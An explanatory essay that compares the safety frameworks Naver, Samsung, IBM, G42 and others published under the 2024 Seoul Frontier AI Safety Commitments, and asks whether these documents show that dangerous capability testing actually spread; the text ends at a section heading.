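# Do safety frameworks from AI companies far from the frontier spread dangerous capability testing?

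## What did companies promise in Seoul, and what is dangerous capability testing?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Sixteen organisations made them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

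Some of the signatories built the most capable models in the world. Naver (a South Korean internet company), Samsung Electronics, IBM and G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi) had their own models, but these were well behind the leading ones. Commentators often summarise these companies' frameworks as statements that their models were below any danger threshold. If the summary is right, the purpose of the frameworks is unclear. A company could learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities while writing a framework, or it could write one without testing anything. Anyone who uses the number of published frameworks to measure how far testing has spread needs to know which happened.

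### The text and its signatories

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs and a few notes. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds a full copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four paragraphs contain most of the substance. In paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

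In paragraph II, each company promises to set out the threshold at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it took action, explain how it chose that threshold, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models are to reaching it. In paragraph III, the companies promise to explain how they will keep risks below the threshold, including how they will protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and it contains the strongest promise. In the extreme case, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

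The remaining paragraphs get less attention, but two of them matter a good deal for companies behind the frontier. The signatories promise in paragraph V to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to do everything in the first four paragraphs, including risk assessment, and in paragraph VI to assign roles and "sufficient resources" to the work. Paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness towards the public, governments and outside experts.

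Companies face no penalty for breaking these commitments. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, quotes a security engineer, Joseph Thacker, who saw no "mention of consequences" in the agreement. The article also quotes Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who thought it "problematic" that companies would decide for themselves what counts as dangerous. Governments took on part of that job as the summit closed, when 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

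Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from the United Arab Emirates. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France) and Zhipu.ai (China). The official list, on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), grew to twenty on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian coding company Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

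### What a company without a frontier model owed

In a note at the end of the text, the signatories define frontier AI as powerful general-purpose models and systems that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They also say that "models" in the commitments means frontier models only. Taken literally, this covers a handful of models at any one time, so a company whose best model trails the leaders promised a framework even though the commitments cover none of its models.

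The promise can be read narrowly. The framework exists to demonstrate responsible development of frontier models, so a company without such models has nothing to demonstrate and could keep the promise with a short statement that it has none, or perhaps by saying nothing. The scope note supports this reading, and so does common sense, since nobody gains much from testing a weak chatbot extensively for bioweapons skills.

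The broad reading starts from the sentence about publication, which binds all the named organisations, sets a date and contains no exemption. The two governments understood it that way. In their announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they wrote that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" about "their frontier AI models", wording that implies every signatory had such models. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, spoke in the same announcement of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, later held all sixteen original signatories to the February deadline, as its press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025), shows. IBM instead described its existing governance in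 *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), published on the day the four newcomers joined, and called it aligned with the "core objectives" of the commitments.

The text favours reading the duty to publish as unconditional and the duty to test as limited to frontier models, because paragraph I is about models and the scope note narrows it. Paragraphs V and VI don't mention models or systems. They are about the company, its abilities and its resources, so the scope note largely doesn't affect them. On this reading, a company behind the frontier had to publish a framework with thresholds and build up some ability to tell whether a model was approaching them, but it did not have to run a full set of dangerous capability tests on every model. Even on the narrow reading, a company has to do a little measurement, since it cannot know that it has nothing in scope until it has compared its models with the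 best ones.

The definition also lacks a date. If "the most advanced models" means those of May 2024, a company that is a year or two behind will soon have models in scope. If it means the most advanced models at any given time, the same company can stay out of scope indefinitely, even as its models become far more capable than any that existed when it signed.

A safety framework for a weak model can have substance without costing much. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a template for companies behind the frontier. Under its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer runs inexpensive tests from the start and may treat its model as safe from causing catastrophe while three conditions hold. The model must score below the frontier models of a stated date (METR's example is early 2024) on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming,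 it must score well below both those models and human experts on inexpensive tests of worrying skills, and the developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Once any condition fails, the company must begin intensive testing and put stronger safeguards in place. Magic adopted a simpler trigger. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company promised to build a full system of dangerous capability evaluations once one of its own models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

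### How a dangerous capability test works

A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, even if it would normally refuse. One example is troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the written instructions biologists follow in experiments. Experiments often fail, and someone trying to produce a pathogen from published instructions would need to work out why. Biologists learn much of that skill through hands-on lab work, so a model that could supply it would remove one obstacle for a novice.

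OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test for this that used 108 questions adapted from ProtocolQA, a question set from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question gives the model a common published protocol with a serious error added, along with a description of the failed result. The model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also answered questions from the test. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus baseline was 54%. All the models compared scored below both.

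The percentages mean little without a human score for comparison and the format of the test. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, METR's template lists 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for its older GPT-4o. But models no longer trail experts at troubleshooting in general. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping with failed laboratory experiments.

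Smaller models have reached expert level on some of these tests too. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model that its developers call relatively small. The model scored 23.8% on 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems, compared with 22.0% for human experts. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one of three other models Meta tested, scored 40.7%.

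A high score of this kind does not show that a model could guide someone to a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as covering "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", and the test's questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. A low score can be more informative. METR's template recommends choosing tasks that a model would have to master before it could do the dangerous thing. If the model cannot do the task even when testers try hard to help it, it very probably lacks the dangerous ability.

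Testers compare a model's results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards. Companies usually describe this level in terms of what people could do with the model. One of OpenAI's thresholds, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements*, is the point at which a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual here means beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. No test measures that directly, so a company has to decide which scores would count as a warning. Under the Seoul text, signatories may also base thresholds on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone can check whether a model has crossed them.

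Most of the work of testing is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do before scoring it. Without it, a tester may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the question was badly worded or the model refused to answer. Meta's testers tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the user's question) and reported the best result. On text-only questions in biology and chemistry, their model did best with no system prompt. In hacking challenges, they gave each model ten attempts and counted one success as a pass. They still noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out, which may help explain why it scored zero on the hardest challenges in one set.

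Meta's team did not retrain the model to remove refusals or improve harmful skills, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This leaves a gap in the testing, because Meta released the weights and anyone with the skill can now do that retraining. OpenAI's policy, again in METR's excerpts, treats any single round of elicitation on a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A company that wants to claim its model cannot do something therefore needs people who know how to draw out a model's capabilities, and enough computing time to do so.

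Unlike a dangerous capability test, a general safety benchmark measures everyday behaviour, such as toxicity, bias or truthfulness. Meta's report includes one called MASK, a set of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it has learned. Of the four models compared, gpt-oss-120b scored highest for honesty, at 87.3% on Meta's preferred measure, while none of the others passed 56%. It also scored highest on the virology questions. If its developer had published only the honesty score, readers would have seen a reassuring number without learning that the model outscored virologists at troubleshooting. Meta's scorers also count an evasive answer on MASK as honest, so a model that declines to answer does well, whereas on a dangerous capability test the same refusal hides what the tester wants to find. When a company says it has tested its model for safety, the first thing to ask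 is which kind of test it ran.

### What a framework from behind the frontier might achieve

Writing a framework could give a company testing capacity, meaning the staff, tools, test sets, computing time and outside help needed for dangerous capability tests. Paragraphs V and VI of the commitments suggest this. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the announcement, judged that most of the signatories had nobody working on dangerous capability evaluation, which left plenty of room for improvement.

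The benefit might instead come later, through precedent. If a company publicly names a threshold and a trigger for deeper testing, outsiders can hold it to them when its models improve, even if it tests very little today. Other developers and legislators may also copy the text. Supporters of the commitments hoped for this from the beginning. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the announcement that the commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety", and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards.

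Or the document may do neither, and only raise the number of companies said to have adopted testing. Sociologists call it ceremonial adoption when an organisation takes on the outward form of a practice for legitimacy but doesn't change its daily work. The forum post raised this kind of worry early on, saying that people paid so little attention to the contents of existing frameworks that a company could publish a nearly meaningless one and nobody might notice. METR keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and warns readers that inclusion is not an endorsement. A count of companies leaves out that warning, and a framework with no tests behind it adds as much to the total as one backed by months of laboratory questions and elicitation.

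## What do the documents of Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 say?

The four companies made the same promise but published very different documents in response. Naver wrote a short framework built around two tables, Samsung wrote five pages about AI in consumer electronics, IBM wrote a newsroom post, and G42 wrote a detailed protocol with thresholds and a rule for pausing development. This section compares the severe risks each company names, its thresholds, its tests and what triggers them, what it tells readers about its existing models, and what it promises to publish.

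The passages on existing models matter most for the common summary. A company makes a below-threshold claim when it says its models lack the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. To do so, it needs a threshold and has to say that a model falls below it.

### Naver

Naver was the quickest of the four, announcing its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit opened and almost eight months before the deadline. In the press release, Naver named two risks: the "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning people lose control of AI systems, and misuse. The framework's main example of misuse is developing biochemical weapons.

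Two English versions of the framework are online. Naver (2024) posted one as a web page on 7 August 2024. The other is a PDF on the company's corporate site, where Naver gives the original publication date as 17 June 2024 but names the NAVER AI Safety Center as the document's manager. Naver founded that centre only in 2026, so the file has changed since 2024. The passages on risks and assessment, including the table of evaluation cycles, are almost identical in the two versions, but only the PDF has a closing section on future plans. The web page is therefore safer evidence of what Naver promised in 2024.

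Naver sorts AI systems into three technological levels to address loss of control. The lowest is "hyperscale AI", which Naver defines only as "hyper-scale AI systems". Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist now or will arrive in the next few years, and future AI means systems that nobody can evaluate yet. Naver aims to evaluate frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. For hyperscale AI, it lists the evaluation cycle as "Non-existent".

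The three-month rule would set the timing of nearly all Naver's evaluations. The sixfold rule matters only if a system improves that much within a single quarter, a pace of almost 1,300-fold a year. Naver does not explain how it would measure a sixfold rise in performance, though it suggests computing power as an indicator, because larger systems usually perform better.

Anthropic had a similar rule in the version of its policy that METR excerpts in *Common Elements*. It promised a full assessment when a model had advanced fourfold in "effective compute" on tests in risky areas, or when six months of improvements to the model had accumulated. But Anthropic compared the results with written thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon. Naver's schedule has no comparable thresholds. Naver writes that it will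 "look for signs of alarm" but doesn't say what would count as one or which test would reveal it.

Naver has a separate table for misuse, which sorts systems by their purpose and by how much they need safeguards. It will release a general-purpose system with little need for safeguards and monitor it afterwards. If the need is high, Naver will add protections before release. It will release a special-purpose system only to authorised users if the need is low, and will not deploy it if the need is high. In the press release, Naver's example of a system it would restrict to qualified users was one for developing biochemical materials.

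Not deploying a system is a serious commitment, but sorting systems by purpose is an awkward way to find dangerous capabilities. People worry about general-purpose models because they may pick up skills that nobody designed them to have. In Naver's table, a chatbot like this counts as general-purpose, and its treatment depends on whether staff judge its need for safeguards to be high. Naver wants its teams to work together to calculate the probability of risks, but it names no measurement that would show whether a model could help a novice produce a pathogen.

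The tests Naver names check general safety rather than dangerous capabilities. It runs its HyperCLOVA X models on three of its own Korean datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which cover bias and sensitive social questions. It also describes a public red-teaming event from April 2024, in which participants tried to provoke bad answers in seven areas, including disinformation, discrimination, cyberattacks and illegal content. The cyberattack category is the closest to a severe risk, but there too participants tested whether the model would refuse rather than what it could do.

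Naver's framework does not assign HyperCLOVA X to a level, but its wording elsewhere suggests that the company's own models were exempt from the quarterly review. In the closing part of the PDF, Naver calls itself the third in the world to build a "hyperscale sovereign language model" centred on Korean. "Hyperscale" is also the name of the level with no evaluation cycle.

That passage probably dates from 2024, although it is missing from the August 2024 web page and a later editor could have written it. The plans around it, for building AI jointly with other countries and for benchmarks suited to each culture, closely match those in the June 2024 press release. Its remark that cultural and geopolitical circumstances affect both the performance and the safety of AI also closely matches one by the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, in that release. A stray Korean heading in the English file also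 suggests that this part is a translation from Korean.

Naver's definition of frontier AI supports the same reading, since HyperCLOVA X was not among the most capable systems of 2024. But "hyperscale" may be just a general label for a large model, and Naver also writes that large language models should get periodic reviews, or an assessment after any major improvement. "Non-existent" could mean no fixed schedule rather than no review.

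HyperCLOVA X probably fell in the exempt level, but the exemption covered only the loss-of-control scale. Naver applies the misuse table to AI systems in general and cites safety updates to HyperCLOVA X as an example of a safeguard. This does not show that Naver exempted its models from all assessment, or that it had measured them and found them safe.

The company promised to keep updating the framework, which it replaced in 2026, and it shares parts of its dataset research, but it did not commit to publishing the results of any quarterly review. Responsibility passes from an internal body called the Future AI Center to a risk management working group and then to the board, which makes the final decisions.

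### Samsung

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework*, from February 2025, has a narrower subject: on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another appliance instead of in a data centre. It covers the dangers of consumer products, such as loss of privacy, unreliable behaviour and malicious attacks on the system. It does not mention biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, and it sets no level of capability at which Samsung would strengthen its safeguards or stop.

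Within that scope, Samsung says it assesses the safety of every model using public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability. Its red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, also simulates security threats.

The work has four phases. Staff first agree with the developers on the likely threats and the scope of the evaluation. They then assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and models to compare it with, and design hostile tests. In the third phase they run manual and automated tests in an environment isolated from the company's products, and send interim reports to the developers. Finally, they plan a second assessment to check that the developers have fixed the problems, for example by retraining the model or choosing a safer one.

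Samsung's framework is broader than Naver's in one respect. Samsung assesses every model and promises to evaluate it periodically throughout its life, with no exempt level and whether or not its performance has risen. The framework also includes several steps that a dangerous capability test would need, such as threat modelling, reference models and retesting. But it doesn't require the team to choose a severe threat, and a model could pass every benchmark Samsung names while giving excellent guidance on laboratory work.

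Samsung could have justified leaving out catastrophic risks by arguing that a model small enough to run on a phone is usually much weaker than the largest models of its day, but it did not. Its framework also does not address a disadvantage of running models on phones. METR points out that safeguards on how people use a model work only while the developer keeps its weights secure. A model on a phone is stored on the customer's device, so Samsung would have a harder time watching for misuse or withdrawing the model than a company running it on its own servers.

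Samsung's evaluators write validation reports, and the company keeps model cards, which are short records of a model's properties and evaluations. Samsung uses both internally to find and reduce risks and does not promise to publish either. Its AI Strategy Team runs the process and updates it as laws change. METR puts Samsung's document in a separate note on its list of safety policies, as an "on-device AI Safety Framework".

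### IBM

IBM's post is the furthest from what the Seoul text describes. The company presents it as "more details" about how its existing governance supports responsible AI, and most of it describes principles, programmes and partnerships. IBM describes AI as a tool whose performance depends on how people develop, train, tune and use it. It sells AI to governments and to companies in fields such as finance, telecommunications and healthcare. It refers to "a wide spectrum of risks" but does not single out a severe one.

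The most concrete part of the post concerns Granite, IBM's family of language models. IBM had published a responsible use guide for Granite in October 2024, five months after the summit, and the post lists the guide's four steps: preparing data, training and alignment, "Model Evaluation and Vulnerabilities Screening", and continuous feedback. A dangerous capability test would belong in the third step, but IBM gives only that step's title in the post and doesn't specify a test, a passing score or an event that would trigger another round. IBM also mentions its own models for detecting risky prompts and responses and several methods for reducing bias, all of which concern a system's everyday behaviour.

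IBM spends more space on the case for open models. It argues that openly available models attract more scrutiny, so people find and patch more vulnerabilities. As evidence of its commitment, it points to the AI Alliance, which it founded with Meta in 2023 and which had grown from 50 members and collaborators to more than 140.

The argument works well for flaws that a new version can repair, but less well for dangerous capabilities. If outsiders discover that a released model can help build a weapon, IBM can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. An open developer therefore has a strong reason to test for such abilities before release, but the post has no rule for doing so.

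IBM reports that Stanford University recognised Granite as one of the most transparent language models. That recognition is for openness about data sources and training methods, so it is not evidence about what Granite can do. According to METR's list, IBM summarised its existing practices in the post "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks".

### G42

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. It is the only one of the four documents that resembles the frameworks of the leading developers. In its press release, G42 (2025) credited METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, with helping to develop it. Their involvement helps explain the resemblance.

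G42 set two thresholds. According to the passages in METR's *Common Elements*, the biological one covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or that helps design novel weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage". The cyber threshold covers automating powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. G42 also discusses biological design tools, which are specialised models for designing biological molecules and systems. It acknowledges that there is less research on testing these tools, but calls it critical to develop measures for them over time.

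G42 was less consistent about a third risk, autonomous operation. The initial list in its framework has only biological and cyber entries, and its website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions". But in the press release, G42 presented autonomous decision-making as a risk its thresholds already assess, and The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also listed autonomous operations among the areas for risk analysis.

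G42 first screens its model with public and in-house benchmarks relevant to a dangerous capability. It then looks for another organisation's model that has been evaluated and found to be "definitively below the capability threshold". If G42's model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold too. This is a relative capability assessment, an inference that a model is low-risk because it scores below one that someone has already tested in depth.

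Suppose another developer tests its model for months and finds that it cannot guide a novice in making a biological weapon, and that model scores 50% on a public virology test. A G42 model that scores 40% could then pass based on the other developer's work, if it also scored lower on the other relevant tests. If the preliminary evaluations cannot rule out a dangerous capability, G42 promises to study the model in depth.

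The presumption saves G42 most of the expense of testing, but the company still has to run relevant benchmarks on its model, which is more than Naver requires for hyperscale AI on its loss-of-control scale. G42 also promises to use prompting, further training and tools to elicit capabilities in its evaluations, partly to overcome refusals. It may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. This matters because G42 has Arabic models, and a test in English could miss what such a model can do in its main language.

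Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) criticize a related practice in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. G42's rule has some protection against this because the comparison model must itself be clearly below the threshold, so a rival's release of a dangerous model would not be enough to satisfy the rule.

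In the same scoring exercise, all twelve companies, including G42, scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on subjective terms, such as "critical damage". G42's threshold does not specify how much damage is critical.

Alongside its thresholds, G42 describes two sets of safeguards, each with four levels. The deployment safeguards cover misuse by people with access to a product, and the security safeguards cover theft of the model's weights and sensitive data. Models at the first level have minimal hazardous capabilities and need no new protections against catastrophe. On its website, G42 mentions open-source release as a possibility at this level.

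At the second deployment level, a determined user should not be able to reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. The website lists real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts as measures for this level. At the second security level, criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. The fourth level for both deployment and security is meant to withstand concerted attempts backed by state programmes.

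The upper levels were partly unfinished. G42 wrote that once a model reached one of its thresholds, the company would add a more advanced threshold to the framework, which would require, for example, level three. This suggests that the two original thresholds required only level two, and that G42 had not yet decided which capabilities would require higher levels.

Under its framework, G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the deployment safeguards a model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. Naver has a rule against deployment but none for pausing development.

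G42's Frontier AI Governance Board reviews the company's most capable models and investigates possible breaches. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. The board's leader, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company. Inception supplied the test suite for a new public leaderboard of biological, chemical and cyber risks, so the process he oversaw relied partly on his own company's tests.

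Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored G42 at 25% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was zero, and Anthropic scored 75%.

G42 planned to carry all this out in stages. The first six months were for governance structures, basic security and "capability definitions", and the next six were for expanding safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. Continuous improvement and outside collaboration would follow. G42 also promised an annual external review and annual transparency reports. The first transparency report, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), appeared in October. In the passage on the framework, G42 repeats the thresholds and ladders and still describes the external audits as planned, but does not state where any of its models stands.

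The earlier material (G42's website summary, its press release and METR's long excerpts from the framework) also contains no statement that a current G42 model is below either threshold. It describes a procedure for reaching that conclusion, but a reader would need to see a named model, a named comparison model and both sets of scores to know that G42 had followed it.

### Cohere and Nvidia

Two other signatories give catastrophic risk less prominence without claiming that their models are too weak to cause it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit opened. Cohere (2025) explained its approach by pointing to "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers. In the framework, Cohere describes AI risk management mainly as protecting models and the information around them from unauthorised access,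 use or disruption, and preventing harm from its products.

METR lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code as the specific harms in Cohere's framework. Some of these are grave, and malware overlaps with the cyber risks that other companies track. But Cohere sets no capability threshold, and it scores 8% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the lowest of any company, against a median of 18%. Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is ready, after "final, multi-faceted evaluations and testing".

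Cohere's focus on business customers is a reason to put some risks first, but it is not evidence that its models lack dangerous abilities. These customers can also run the models on their own premises, where Cohere has no access to their data, so it could not count on monitoring to catch someone using a model to plan an attack.

Nvidia comes closer to the Seoul text. METR's excerpts from Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment list cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and large-scale unlawful discrimination as potential risks of frontier models. A model's risk category depends on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Nvidia promises that if a model shows frontier capabilities before release, only essential staff will have access to its weights. It also plans to limit customers' freedom to retrain such models in ways that would add dangerous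 skills or weaken refusals.

Nvidia combines formal evaluations with interviews of its engineers, hoping to catch warning signs that a test score would miss. According to METR's analysis, Nvidia, like Cohere, sets no capability threshold, so it is hard to tell what result would trigger its promised pause in development.

METR describes the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere as emphasising risks in particular domains "rather than focusing solely on catastrophic risk". Nvidia names catastrophic risks and makes its precautions conditional on what a model can do, while Cohere focuses on other risks. Neither company argues in METR's excerpts that catastrophic risk does not apply to its models.

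### Does the common summary hold?

The documents do not support the claim that the four companies placed their models below danger thresholds. Samsung and IBM could not have done so, because neither set a threshold. Naver probably left its models out of one kind of review, but because of their category, not because it measured them against a stated limit. G42 had thresholds and a sensible way to check them, but its public summary, its press release and METR's excerpts give no results for any model.

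The summary may have arisen from METR's introduction to the screening rules of G42 and Magic, which remarks that some companies "have not yet trained and deployed frontier models" and will test intensively only when they get closer. A reader could mistake this for a claim by G42 about its own models. Similarly, a reader could take Naver's exemption of a type of system from scheduled reviews to mean that Naver has found the system safe, although a finding of safety requires evidence that an exemption does not.

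The clear claims of this kind in METR's collection come from leading developers. OpenAI, which calls the higher of its two thresholds Critical, wrote, "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". xAI reported that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks, and that it therefore relied on its basic refusal policy against such misuse. It also promised to reassess the risk in future releases. None of the four companies behind the frontier said anything as specific about its own models.

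| | Naver, June 2024 | Samsung, February 2025 | IBM, February 2025 | G42, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | Loss of control; misuse, including biochemical weapons | None | None | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations |
| Capability thresholds | None; three broad technological levels | None | None | One biological and one cyber threshold |
| Tests | Korean datasets on bias and social questions; public red-teaming; no dangerous capability test named | Toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability benchmarks; security red-teaming | "Model Evaluation and Vulnerabilities Screening", without details | Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, then in-depth tests with elicitation |
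| Trigger | Three months or a sixfold rise for frontier AI; no cycle for hyperscale AI | Every model, with periodic re-evaluation | None stated | Preliminary tests throughout a model's life; deeper tests if these cannot rule out danger |
| Current models | HyperCLOVA X probably in the hyperscale level; no capability result | No capability claim | Granite praised for transparency; no capability claim | No below-threshold claim in the website summary, press release or METR's excerpts |
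| Publication | Framework updates; no promise of test results | No promise of test results | Granite guide already public; no promise of test results | Annual transparency reports; public risk leaderboard |

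## How many companies adopted capability testing, and who should be counted?

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the time of the Paris summit. Fourteen, twelve, nine or seven of them could be counted as having taken up capability testing, depending on the counting rule, and all four figures come from the same public documents. The rules differ over what it means to adopt a practice, a question sociologists debated long before safety frameworks existed.

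### Adopting a practice and carrying it out

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from those who began it to others. The standard account is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, which drew together studies of how farmers, doctors and others took up new tools and methods. Rogers separated an organisation's decision to adopt a practice, including the research and planning that lead up to it, from the work of implementing the practice afterwards. During implementation, staff adapt the practice and the organisation to each other and work out what the practice means in ordinary cases, until nobody thinks of it as new. The managers who make the decision often do not have to do this work, so a practice can stall soon after they announce it.

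A published framework is evidence that a company has decided to adopt dangerous capability testing, but the framework can describe every step of a test that nobody has run.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a theoretical essay with no new data, John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation might deliberately stop at the decision to adopt a practice. They argued that organisations set up the offices, procedures and programmes their society regards as proper because this brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps the work. When the official procedures get in the way of the work, the organisation adopts them ceremonially, which means it keeps them apart from the work, avoids close inspection and relies on everyone's good faith.

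If their argument is right, a company that has adopted testing ceremonially should be more willing to publish its procedures than its results. Naver, Samsung and IBM fit that description, since none of them promised to publish test results. But a company might also keep results private for commercial reasons, or because detailed results on biological weapons could help people who want to make them.

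Two later studies tested related ideas on large groups of organisations. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, followed civil service reform in American cities from 1880 to 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with competitive examinations for city jobs. Cities adopted it quickly where their state required it and slowly elsewhere. Among cities that were not required to adopt it, characteristics such as the make-up of the population helped predict which ones did so in the early years, but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, while later ones did so to conform to what was by then expected of a proper city government. They inferred these motives from the statistics and did not check whether the examinations in the later cities were less genuine.

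In *Customization or Conformity?*, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) looked more closely at what organisations did under the label they had adopted. The study covered more than 2,700 American hospitals and total quality management, a method in which staff continually measure and improve their own processes. Early adopters tended to adapt the method to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to copy the standard version and gained legitimacy instead.

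The pattern holds only partly for AI companies. Three signatories had frameworks before Seoul, and METR's first comparison of policies, in August 2024, covered only those three. All three frameworks set capability thresholds and promised to elicit a model's full abilities. Nine more companies had published policies by December 2025. According to METR, six of these set thresholds and four promise elicitation. The later policies are therefore less complete on average, as the theory of late adoption would predict, although nine companies are very few compared with 2,700 hospitals.

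The hospital study fits less well on copying. The hospitals that adopted late copied the standard form, whereas Naver, Samsung and IBM all departed from it, and Naver was among the first to publish anything. Only G42 followed the standard form closely, and its document is the most demanding of the four. A company that wants legitimacy without taking on demanding commitments may do better with an unusual document than with a faithful copy of a leading developer's framework, which would include rules about pausing development that could later become a burden.

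Tolbert and Zucker's cities are a closer parallel. A company with weak models has little of the problem that a safety framework addresses, so it probably publishes one for other reasons. It may do so for the sake of its relations with governments and customers, which would make the framework ceremonial, or because it plans to build stronger models, which would make it a sensible investment. We cannot tell which from the publication date. The companies also shared a deadline, so one that published in February 2025 may only have been meeting it.

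### An earlier set of promises

The closest evidence on early and late adopters in AI concerns a different pledge, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tested its models with outside red teams, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

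Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. But six of the first seven signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and these six had the highest scores. It is therefore unclear from the data whether the higher scores came from signing early or from being a large developer with staff to spare. Companies also received a zero for work they had done but not disclosed. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, including IBM, Cohere and Nvidia, as well as Meta, which had signed in the first round.

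The promises in the White House text at first covered only models more powerful than any in the industry. In September 2023, when IBM, Cohere, Nvidia and five others joined, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's best so far. Under that wording, each new flagship model from IBM would be covered, however far it trailed the leaders. The Seoul definition went back to the industry-wide comparison.

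### Fourteen, twelve, nine or seven

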